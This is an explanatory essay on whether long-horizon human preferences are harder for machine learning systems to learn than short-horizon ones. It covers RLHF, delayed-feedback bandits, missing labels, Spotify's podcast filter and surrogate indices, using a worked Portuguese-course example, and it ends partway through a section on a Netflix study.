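# Are Long-Horizon Human Preferences Harder to Learn than Short-Horizon Ones?

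## What a long-horizon preference is and how preferences are learned

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Developers of chat assistants rely on it heavily. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the assistant to produce more answers of the kind people pick. The judges usually decide within minutes of reading. Yet much of what people want from an assistant, such as a new skill, a mended friendship or a better job, takes months to arrive. A long-horizon preference is a preference about these delayed consequences. It is not obvious that such preferences are harder for a machine to learn than preferences about the next minute. Even if they are, the delay itself may not be the cause, because several other difficulties tend to accompany it.

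Suppose a user wants to speak Portuguese with her husband's parents and asks an assistant how to begin. The assistant recommends an evening course with two lessons a week and a fair amount of homework. After one minute, she can tell whether the answer was clear, friendly and within her budget. After two weeks, she knows whether the teacher is good and whether she can keep up with the homework. After a year, she knows whether she can hold a conversation in Portuguese. Her judgments at these three points may differ. She might be delighted with the answer at first but drop the course in the second month, or she might think the course sounds like a chore and still learn the language from it.

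The horizon of a preference is the time between an action and the last consequence that counts in judging it. Her wish for a clear and polite answer has a horizon of about a minute, and her wish to speak Portuguese has a horizon of a year. The horizon depends on what she cares about, not on when somebody asks her. She already has the year-long preference in the first minute, but she lacks evidence about which recommendation would serve it. Her judgment at the end of the conversation is immediate feedback, and her judgment after seeing the consequences, real or simulated, is hindsight feedback. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, makes the same distinction for chatbots that advise customers, separating a customer's satisfaction on the spot from whether her decision turns out to meet her preferences.

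Critics say that current practice relies almost entirely on judgments people make in about a minute. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this narrow focus "alignment myopia" and reject the assumption that people's immediate preferences show what will do them good later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define long-horizon outcomes as effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after the interaction ends, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. They add that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed anything. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for new preference datasets with longer time horizons. These papers argue for changing current practice and do not audit what companies do. The machine learning researcher Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, describes the collection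 of preference data as the most opaque part of modern training, so outsiders cannot say how many delayed judgments commercial developers use. The published recipes, however, fit the critics' description.

### From a choice to a training signal

Those recipes go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without a hand-written score for good behaviour. A person watched two clips of the robot moving, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each response took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score behaviour. A second network, the policy, which selects the robot's actions, learned by trial and error to get as high a score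 as possible. Its new behaviour supplied new clips for people to judge. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to describe with a hand-written score.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, training on about 31,000 further prompts shifted the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

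Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. This matters for long horizons because a contractor who compares two replies to the Portuguese question will never attend the class, so he can't give hindsight feedback a year later. Some services do ask the users themselves, for instance by showing them two answers side by side, but users vote on the spot, before they have any hindsight.

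The step from choices to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. Each option has a positive strength p, and A's chance of winning is its share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network's score r can be negative, so Lambert replaces each p with exp(r), which is always positive. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives the formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both does not change the prediction.

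Suppose A is the evening course and B is a cheerful phone app that promises fluency in ten minutes a day, and that the scores r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 2 describe how people judge them after one minute. The difference r(A) − r(B) is −1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. About 27 people in 100 therefore pick the course and 73 pick the app. Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the scores from the choices. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when somebody picks the app and 1.31 when somebody picks the course. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty, which over these 100 choices is lowest when the app's score is almost exactly 1 higher than the course's.

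Now suppose that the same 100 people could try both options for a year, and that 88 of them would then choose the course. The same formula turns these verdicts into a difference of 2 in favour of the course. It has no term for time, so it converts one-minute and one-year verdicts into scores equally well. In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards within a clip without discounting, that is, without giving later moments less weight. They remark in a footnote that this could be read as assuming that a person does not mind when things happen within the clip. That assumption is harmless over two seconds, but it would be a strong assumption about what people want over a year.

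The version used for language models takes even less account of later consequences. As Lambert explains, RLHF in its usual form has no environment. The prompts come from a dataset, the whole answer receives one score, and a further term in the objective keeps the model close to where it started. Nothing the user does afterwards affects the score. In this setup, later consequences can influence training only through what the judge expects when making the choice. Developers can also reward the final result of a longer task, or each step along the way, but this brings its own problems.

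### Six senses of "short" and "long"

Researchers have confused one another by using "short-term" and "long-term" for several things besides timing. Issa Rice listed six in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper. The table shows what each one means for the language course.

| What varies | "Short" | "Long" |
|---|---|---|
| How far off the consequences are | She wants a pleasant Tuesday evening | She wants to speak Portuguese in a year |
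| Judging acts or pursuing goals | The assistant picks the next action that she would rate highest | The assistant plans freely toward her fluency |
| Amount of reflection | What she would answer now | What she would answer after long thought, perhaps with help |
| Depth of search | The assistant considers a few obvious courses | The assistant explores many plans and finds consequences that are easy to miss |
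| De dicto or de re | The assistant tries to do "what she wants", whatever that is | The assistant tries to do the particular thing that she does in fact want |
| Understandable or evaluable | She can follow the reasons for the advice unaided | She can check the reasons by some procedure that uses AI assistants |

An example from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) illustrates the fifth row. An assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what its employer wants de dicto but not de re, because the employer doesn't want it to buy apples. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned. Its mistake is factual, and better knowledge would correct it.

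Christiano replied to the list that by "short" he meant the first two senses, which he considered practically the same. He means preferences about the near future, but he ranks near futures largely by what will follow from them. He uses "preferences-on-reflection" for the long end of the third row. He set aside depth of search because it concerns how well a system optimizes rather than what it optimizes, and he treated de dicto and de re as another independent matter. One participant objected that, on a literal reading of the first sense, an AI that served our short-term preferences would give us candy and junk food, because we like the taste and abstain only for the sake of later. Christiano answered that he normally wrote about wants such as staying in control, being well informed and acquiring resources, not wants that end in the near future.

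The forum post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the point with chess and AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move that the network proposes immediately. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after a great deal of search. According to the post, for a sensible program this last preference amounts to the true probability of winning after each possible move. So a preference about the next move can already depend on how the game is likely to end.

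From here on, "horizon" has only the meaning given in the first row of the table, and every consequence that counts in the judgment counts toward it. By this measure, AlphaZero's considered preference about its next move has a long horizon. So do most of Christiano's "short-term preferences-on-reflection", which concern near-term actions but depend on distant results. When the length of the behaviour being judged or the amount of reflection matters, it is better to name it directly.

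Mixing the senses does real damage to arguments. Somebody may say that short-term preferences are easy to learn, with quick unreflective verdicts in mind. Somebody else may say that an AI which follows our short-term preferences would serve us well, and mean preferences about the next action after full consideration of where it leads. Put together, the two statements promise a system that is both easy to train and good for its users, but only because "short-term" changed its meaning on the way. (Whether preferences about near things are enough to secure good results far off is a dispute in its own right.)

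The term "narrow" has caused similar confusion. In *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, a guide to one of Christiano's proposals for training AI, Wei Dai writes that Christiano once used "short-term" and "narrow" interchangeably but later stopped. Dai also warns that Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean a person's actual preferences, which long and well-assisted thought might reveal, rather than what the person would state if asked now.

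*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Christiano, distinguishes two kinds of system. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes and could go on pursuing them after the person's death, while a narrow system learns the subgoals the person is working on, such as making an appointment. But a narrow goal can have a long horizon, so the terms "narrow" and "short-horizon" should be kept separate. Passing a Portuguese exam next June, for example, is a limited aim, but its result is months away. The essay judges the narrow approach relatively tractable because of how much of a person's values a machine has to grasp, which doesn't directly support the view that near preferences are easier to learn than distant ones.

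### Three meanings of "harder to learn"

"Harder" is also ambiguous. It can mean that learning takes more data, that it produces systematic errors, or that there is no settled fact to learn. Each problem has a different remedy, so it matters which one an argument or experiment is about.

The data requirement is the number of labels, meaning recorded human judgments, that a system needs to learn a preference to a given accuracy. Christiano and colleagues explicitly aimed for an agent that produces behaviour people prefer while asking them as few questions as possible. In their robot experiments they used 700 human comparisons per task. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. These random answers make each label less informative, but they favour neither clip, so their effect averages out as labels accumulate. Similarly, in the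 evening course example, whether the user speaks Portuguese after a year depends on her health, her job and her luck with teachers as well as on the recommendation, so her verdict alone is weak evidence about the recommendation. If these other factors vary at random, the verdicts of enough users will still show which recommendation was better.

Systematic error is error that remains no matter how many labels of the available kind a developer collects. The invented numbers above contain such an error. A hundred one-minute verdicts give a rough estimate of the app's advantage and a million give a precise one, but if the aim was fluency after a year, both estimate the wrong quantity. More data makes matters worse in one respect, because it gives the developer good statistical grounds for confidence in the score. Fixing the error requires a different kind of label or judges who foresee the consequences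 better.

Systematic error also has sources that have little to do with waiting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that choices alone may not identify the preference behind them. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples. But the purchases also fit a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible course of events, that gives the value one to exactly this sequence. Without some restriction on utility functions, no record of purchases can rule out the second explanation, because a similar function can be written for any longer sequence. The argument is theoretical, and practical reward models do impose restrictions, but it shows that what a learner infers depends on its assumptions as well as the data.

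Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make an argument that bears directly on time. The standard mathematics values a whole sequence of events as a sum of rewards, one for each step, where each reward depends only on the situation and the action at that step. They observe that such a sum cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each situation includes the relevant history. Suppose the user promised her mother-in-law that she would finish the course. A model without the promise in its inputs will assign the wrong value to attending the last lesson, no matter how many last lessons it has labels for. Fixing this requires changing what the model can represent, for instance by letting it score whole sequences of events, but more flexible functions are harder to identify from choices and harder to compute with.

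In the third meaning, a system cannot learn a preference because the person does not have it, or has it in contradictory forms. Researchers usually justify putting preferences on a single scale with a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which applies to people whose preferences are complete, consistent and meet a few further conditions. In Lambert's view, essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences drift during labelling and change with the way a question presents the options. Lambert also reports in *The Nature of Preferences* that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively difficult to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences, and that some behavioural economists have argued that preferences exist only as a methodological tool.

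People's preferences can have gaps, where they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who might have such a gap when choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent a gap. The closest it can come is a tie. The 2017 experiments let people say that they could not compare two clips, then left those comparisons out of the data. That was sensible for robots, but it meant that the reward model's training data contained no evidence of gaps.

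Long-horizon preferences can conflict in particularly striking ways. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines a person who does not want to live beyond a hundred but who will, in every year of life, want to live until the next. More labels will not settle which of these wishes an assistant should follow. Somebody has to decide, preferably the person concerned. But short-horizon preferences can be unsettled too. Lambert opens the same chapter with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different AI models, and asks which is better. A reader can judge the poems right away, but the question has no factual answer in the way that "Who is president of the United States?" does. If a study finds that people disagree or waver over long-run questions, it would therefore need a comparison with short-run questions before it could attribute the difficulty to the long horizon.

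### Easy to state, hard to apply

Some long-horizon preferences are very easy to learn as general wishes. Nearly everybody would agree with "I want to be healthy," and most people will agree with it again next year. An assistant can record the wish the first time a user states it. It is harder to learn what the wish implies for a given choice, such as whether to take the night shift or run on a sore knee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class health among the "thick" evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate, and note that language models seem to learn from human text roughly how people use such words. That is not enough to predict how a particular job will affect a particular person's sleep.

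Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who worked with AI at first became more productive but gradually lost some of their expertise. Presumably all of them would have said on the first day that they wanted to remain good doctors, and any reward model could easily have learned that preference. The missing information was how the tool would affect their skills, which took months to become clear.

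This distinction affects how a label should be interpreted. When the user with the Portuguese in-laws prefers the app after one minute, her choice combines what she wants with a guess about what will work. If the guess is wrong, a reward model that fits her choice will include the error in its estimate of her preferences and score apps too highly for people who want to speak Portuguese. It would be better to learn her goal from what she says and estimate each option's chance of success from the results of earlier students. Her goal of speaking Portuguese in a year still leaves open how many evenings with her children she would give up for it, and she may not have a view on that until she has missed a few.

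## Labels that arrive late and carry little signal

Estimating a course's chance of success from earlier students' results means waiting for those results. Suppose every student truthfully reports, a year after the assistant recommends a course, whether she can hold a conversation in Portuguese. This label measures exactly the right thing, but the assistant has to keep giving advice in the meantime, and a single piece of advice has little influence on how anyone's year turns out.

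### What waiting costs

Theorists study the first difficulty through the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and each time sees only the reward of the option it chose. An assistant that recommends one of several courses to each new student faces this problem, because it can learn about a course only by sending students to it. The standard measure of loss is regret, the total reward the best single option would have given minus the total the learner received.

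Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how late rewards affect regret. In the stochastic case, where each option has a fixed average and rewards vary around it at random, their method takes an ordinary bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of reports for each option. When the algorithm picks option A and a report on A is waiting in the queue, the algorithm receives it at once. When the queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing A in the real world until a report on A arrives. Reports on A are interchangeable, so the algorithm runs just as it would without delay. The only waste is the extra choices of A made while waiting, and these cannot exceed the largest number of reports on A outstanding at one time. This gives:

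regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most reports outstanding)

The gap is the difference between the best option's average reward and another option's. Suppose that 50 in 100 students become fluent with one course and 40 in 100 with another, a gap of 0.1, and that the assistant advises one student a day. If reports arrive a year late, at most 365 reports on the worse course can be pending, so the delay adds a loss of at most 365 × 0.1, or about 37 successes. This limit is the same whether the service runs for two years or twenty, so the added loss per student shrinks toward zero as the service continues. With a thousand students a day, the limit is about 36,500 successes, spread over a thousand times as many students.

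In the adversarial case, rewards no longer have fixed averages and can change from round to round in the worst possible way. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of the algorithm in turn. If reports arrive τ rounds late, τ + 1 copies are enough for each to get its report before its next turn, but each copy learns from only n/(τ + 1) of the n rounds. A good algorithm's regret typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the copies' combined regret grows as (τ + 1) × √(n/(τ + 1)), which equals √(τ + 1) × √n. A delay of 99 rounds therefore multiplies the regret bound by ten.

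Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this multiplication was unavoidable for bandits, and it later proved avoidable. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(kn) + √(D log k), where k is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. No algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor. So delay adds a separate term in the adversarial case too, but that term keeps growing as the learner runs, because every late label increases D.

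The simple stochastic result also assumes that a report's delay is unrelated to its content, which is often false for long-horizon outcomes. A student who drops out in the second month can report failure then, but a student who succeeds can report it only at the end of the year. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies delays that depend on outcomes. If the learner treats each option separately, the added loss is still only about the longest average delay. If it describes the options by shared features, such as price and class size, so that reports on one course inform its estimates of the others, the added loss can grow with the square root of the number of features.

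In all these models, the learner can match each report to the decision it is about. Delay does more damage when a late label could stem from many earlier actions. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in simulations that a policy learned less from supervisors who took control late than from those who did so promptly. For example, a supervisor who steps in just before a robot hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the path.

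Delay does the most harm when the world changes before the labels arrive. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) point out that if conditions change abruptly as often as labels take to arrive, every label describes a situation that no longer exists, and no learning is possible. A developer that replaces its assistant every six months would have this problem if labels about how talking to the old assistant affected people took a year to arrive. But labels about the evening course would stay useful however often the assistant was replaced, provided the course kept its teachers and syllabus.

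Signals that arrive early can help even then. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends books. A book's popularity may change by the week, but they assume that a constant share of the people who download it go on to read it. Their algorithm estimates download rates from recent data and the reading rate from older, delayed data. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows that early signals do not improve the worst-case regret if their link to the final result can change arbitrarily. If the link is stable, they help as long as there are fewer possible signals than rounds of delay.

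### "No" or "not yet"

A student who has not reported success after a year may have failed, or she may still be learning. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021), which is about purchases after ad clicks, distinguishes real negatives, where no purchase will ever come, from fake negatives, where the purchase has not happened yet. Recording both as "no" creates a systematic error that can reverse a ranking, even when every report is accurate. Suppose that 60 in 100 students on the evening course eventually hold a conversation, half of them within the first year, and that 35 in 100 users of the phone app do, all within the first year. A count after one year would rank the app above the course, 35 to 30.

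Leaving out cases whose labels haven't arrived doesn't solve the problem. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) simulated data in which "yes" and "no" were equally common but "no" arrived six times as fast on average. When the observation window closed, about 97% of the "no" labels had arrived but only 45% of the "yes" labels had. So "yes" made up less than a third of the visible labels, and a missing label meant "yes" about 95% of the time. A classifier trained only on the visible labels stopped improving at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best achievable, and so did one that counted missing labels as "no". A third classifier replaced each missing label with the probability of "yes" given that the label hadn't arrived, and its excess error fell to zero. But this classifier was given the true delay rates, which a real developer would have to estimate, generally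 by following some cases to the end.

The absence of an outcome can be informative quite early. Gaikwad also analysed about 16 million advertising clicks from the company Criteo, with purchases tracked for up to 30 days. Knowing whether a purchase had happened within 12 hours removed about 45% of the uncertainty about whether one would happen at all. By 30 days, almost no uncertainty remained.

Waiting longer for labels can also reduce error. In another of Gaikwad's simulations, the learner had a fixed period for collecting data, and labels became more accurate the longer it waited to read them. Reading labels immediately gave an excess error of 6.8 percentage points. A moderate wait brought this close to zero, but a longer wait raised it again because too few cases finished in time. A developer who can't wait can instead contact some of the silent students. If the developer picks them at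 random and they answer, each answer is as useful as a full label. In Gaikwad's tests, picking cases where the model was unsure and the label was likely to be missing was more efficient.

### A small effect on a noisy year

Now suppose that all the labels have arrived. The developer still has to detect the recommendation's effect among everything else that happened to the students. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

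n = 16 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Suppose, for illustration, that recommending the course instead of the app changes students' satisfaction with the conversation by 0.2 standard deviations and how well they speak a year later by 0.02. Detecting the immediate effect requires 16/0.2², or 400 people per group. The long-run effect is one tenth the size, so detecting it requires a hundred times as many people: 16/0.02², or 40,000 per group. The developer would have to follow 80,000 students for a year to compare just two recommendations, which is more than twice the number of prompts OpenAI used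 to train its whole reward model. A large platform could easily find 80,000 users, but a company that pays people for their judgments would struggle.

A longer period dilutes effects that fade, but it can make lasting effects easier to detect. Suppose a recommendation makes a student practise ten minutes more on the first day and has no further influence, while her practice time varies independently from day to day for other reasons. Over 100 days, the recommendation still adds only ten minutes to her total, but the standard deviation of the total is ten times that of a single day, so d falls to a tenth. If the recommendation instead adds ten minutes every day, the effect on the total is 100 times as large while the standard deviation is still only ten times as large, so d rises tenfold and a hundredth as many students would be enough to detect it.

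Dilution can also be severe over short horizons. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes 25 field experiments with at least 500,000 people each. Most of them produced confidence intervals for the return on advertising spending that were more than 100% wide, and even the narrowest exceeded 50%. In the 1,673 randomised trials analysed in *Close Enough?* (2022), most campaigns changed the probability of the intended outcome by less than one percentage point. The effect of an advertisement on purchases is fairly immediate, but it is hard to measure because the advertisement is a weak cause among many strong ones. An action is often a similarly weak cause of outcomes a year later. In both cases, dilution increases the amount of data needed but does not create a systematic error.

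### Learning from the first few days

A learner can update its estimate each day while it waits for the final label, because most outcomes gradually become more predictable. Two papers called *Impatient Bandits* apply this idea to podcast recommendations on Spotify (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023; Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025). The second adds a theoretical analysis and a test on real users.

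Spotify wanted to recommend shows that people would keep listening to. The reward was the number of days a user listened to a show during roughly two months after discovering it. This measures engagement, so it doesn't show whether listeners were glad they spent the time. New shows are hard to evaluate because nobody has a two-month record with a show released last week. The researchers used 8.77 million listening records from 400 shows, each marking the days one user listened. They fitted their model to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 others from early 2022. The median show averaged 3.4 listening days.

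The first part of the method is a Bayesian filter, a procedure that starts with a belief about a quantity and revises it as evidence arrives. From the older shows, the filter learns three things: the average listening pattern, how the patterns of different shows vary, and how much individual listeners vary around their show's pattern. For a single piece of early evidence, the update is:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (observed − expected)

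The weight is the covariance between the early evidence and the final reward, divided by the total variance of the early evidence, which is the variance between shows plus the variance due to chance among listeners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of new listeners return within a week on an average show, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between shows. Average listening is 4 days, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days, and its correlation with the return rate is 0.8. If a new show has a very large number of listeners and 40% of them return, the weight is 0.12 days per percentage point. The estimate then rises from 4 days to 5.2, and the standard deviation of the belief falls from 1.5 to 0.9. If only 21 people have tried the show, chance contributes as much variance as the differences between shows. The weight then halves, the estimate rises to 4.6, and the standard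 deviation falls to about 1.2. The real filter makes this calculation for all the days observed so far, including their correlations with one another.

The second part uses Thompson sampling to choose what to recommend. For each recommendation, the algorithm draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show's value and picks the show with the highest draw. It often picks shows with good records, but it sometimes picks a new show whose value is uncertain, which generates evidence about that show. As data from the first days of listening arrives, the distributions narrow, and the algorithm drops weak shows long before their two months are over.

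McDonald and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited listeners, the first eight days of podcast data would explain half of the variance between shows in the final reward, and the first month would explain 95%. Both teams then ran simulations on the 200 test shows, comparing the method with three alternatives that also used Thompson sampling. One waited for the full label. Another used only a fixed proxy, whether the listener came back the day after discovering the show. The third was a hypothetical oracle that had the whole record immediately. The method did only slightly worse than the oracle. The version that waited made poor choices for the first 60 days and then improved. Because of systematic error, the proxy version settled on a few shows that were not the best and kept recommending them.

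Zhang and colleagues also simulated a changing catalogue of 60 shows, in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. Each new show left after 60 days, just as its first full labels were coming in, which is close to the extreme case Vernade and colleagues described. Waiting for the full label now did no better than using the fixed proxy, and the method had less than half the cumulative regret of either.

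The live test, which involved hundreds of millions of users over two months, compared the filter with a system that waited for complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the filter increased 60-day listening per recommendation shown by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7% and listening minutes by over 10%, while users discovered slightly fewer shows. The live version ranked shows by their estimated value without deliberately exploring uncertain ones, so these gains come from the filter, not Thompson sampling. The test did not include a system trained on a fixed short-term proxy, so the only direct comparison with the day-two proxy comes from the simulations.

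In Zhang and colleagues' theory, early evidence reduces the regret caused by delay. The theory multiplies the upper bound on regret by the ratio of the belief's standard deviation with early evidence to its standard deviation without it. In the invented example with many listeners, this factor is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. The podcast figures, again with unlimited listeners, imply a factor of about 0.71 after eight days and 0.22 after a month, so more than three quarters of the bound disappears before the first full label arrives. If early evidence has a correlation of ρ with the final reward, the factor is √(1 − ρ²). The reduction therefore ranges from zero for uninformative evidence to 100% for perfect evidence, but a correlation of 0.5 removes only 13% of the bound, 0.8 removes 40% and 0.95 removes 69%.

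A negative correlation is just as useful as a positive one. If students who enjoy the first lesson most tend to give up soonest, a filter can use that pattern, but only after learning it from earlier students who were followed for the whole year. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the filter had learned from older shows with an uninformative prior, it did about as badly as waiting for the full label.

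## Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run measurements

The podcast filter worked only because it had learned from older shows how the first days of listening relate to the following two months. Medical researchers have long relied on similar relations, using an early measurement, called a surrogate, in place of a later outcome. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink because counting deaths would take years. If every long-horizon preference had a good surrogate, delay would hardly matter, because developers could replace each late label with an early one, but it is hard to know when an early measurement is a reliable substitute.

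### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the long-run outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records who received a treatment and how they were doing soon afterwards, but not how things turned out. The second consists of records on other people, with their early measurements and final outcomes but no information about treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in these records among people with given early measurements:

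index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is people's characteristics before the treatment, such as age. Researchers estimate this function from the records and use it to predict Y for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-run effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average prediction in the untreated group.

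In the simplest case, the function is a weighted sum. Suppose a developer wants to know how a new recommendation affects students' scores, out of 100, in a Portuguese conversation test a year later. After six weeks, the developer knows how many hours a week each student practises and how she scored in a vocabulary quiz. Among earlier students, each extra hour of weekly practice was associated with 4 more points in the conversation test, and each extra point in the quiz with 0.5 more. If the new recommendation raises practice by half an hour a week and quiz scores by 6 points, the predicted long-run effect is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6, or 5 points. The predicted scores leave out the effects of illnesses, new jobs and other events in the remaining 46 weeks, so they vary less between students than the real scores will. This makes small effects easier to detect.

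The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Once X is taken into account, nothing that affects the outcome also influences who gets the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early measurements and characteristics, knowing who had the treatment does not help to predict the outcome. This fails if part of the effect bypasses the measurements. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores miss.
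- **Comparability.** The same early measurements predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the records.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot be used to test whether these assumptions all hold, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome for any person. Testing the assumptions requires long-run follow-up of treated people, which the method was meant to avoid.

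Old experiments sometimes provide that follow-up. In the late 1980s, a California job programme called GAIN assigned welfare recipients at random, and researchers followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated the 5,445 participants in Riverside as the experiment and set their long-run results aside. They built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there. In Riverside, the programme had raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Its effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so a forecast that assumed the early effect would last would have been more than 80% too high. The index, which used employment, earnings and welfare payments from the same six quarters, put the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate, a gain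 in precision equivalent to following about 2.4 times as many people.

The index needed most of those six quarters. With data from only the first quarter, it predicted an effect of 1.1 points. In the hidden results, people in the programme still did 5.2 points better over the nine years than others with the same first-quarter record, so one quarter of data missed most of the effect. Among people with the same six-quarter record, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

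Comparability failed even with six quarters of data. People in Riverside had long-run employment about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. But under Athey and colleagues' formula for the resulting bias, a gap that is the same at every level of the early measurements cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other, which may be why the estimate was still good. The estimate still depends heavily on the assumptions. With six quarters of data, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability, so dropping either assumption leaves even the sign unknown.

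### How a surrogate gets the sign wrong

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes themselves worse. Athey and colleagues give clickbait as an example. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But a misleading advertisement can attract more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

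The same thing could happen with a language app whose developer's only surrogate is the number of lessons a user completes in the first month. In past records, users' chance of holding a conversation after a year is 2 percentage points higher for each extra lesson, largely because keen students do more lessons. A new version of the app cuts the lessons into short games. Users complete 10 more lessons in the first month, so the index predicts a gain of 20 percentage points. But the games take up time that users used to spend speaking, and their true chance of holding a conversation falls by 7 points. Collecting more records from the old version would not correct the prediction.

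A second measurement can correct the error. Suppose the developer also records how many minutes a day each user spends speaking. With both measurements in the index, each extra lesson adds only 0.5 points to the prediction, and each extra daily minute of speaking adds 3. If the new version adds 10 lessons and removes 4 daily minutes of speaking, the index predicts a change of 0.5 × 10 − 3 × 4 = −7 points. This is why Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates, although no particular set is guaranteed to be complete.

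The predicted effect can have the wrong sign even if a change affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a service where a change affects loyal and wavering subscribers differently. As an invented example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 subscribers would stay in any case and 200 are close to cancelling. The change makes the loyal subscribers watch 30 minutes more a week and the waverers 10 minutes less. Average viewing rises by 22 minutes, and people who watched more in the past were more likely to stay, so the index predicts fewer cancellations. But the extra viewing comes from subscribers who would have stayed anyway, and some of the waverers cancel. If the developer could identify the waverers, a separate index for each group would solve the problem. *The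 Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases where such differences are hidden.

### Two weeks of data and two months of results

These examples show that surrogates can fail, but not how often they do. The largest published check comes from a team at Netflix, separate from the podcast researchers. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments on recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms, meaning groups of members where each group received a different version. The long-run outcome was a measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. The researchers fitted one version of the index to the same members' data from before the experiment and another to data from a similar experiment. The two versions gave closely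 matching results.

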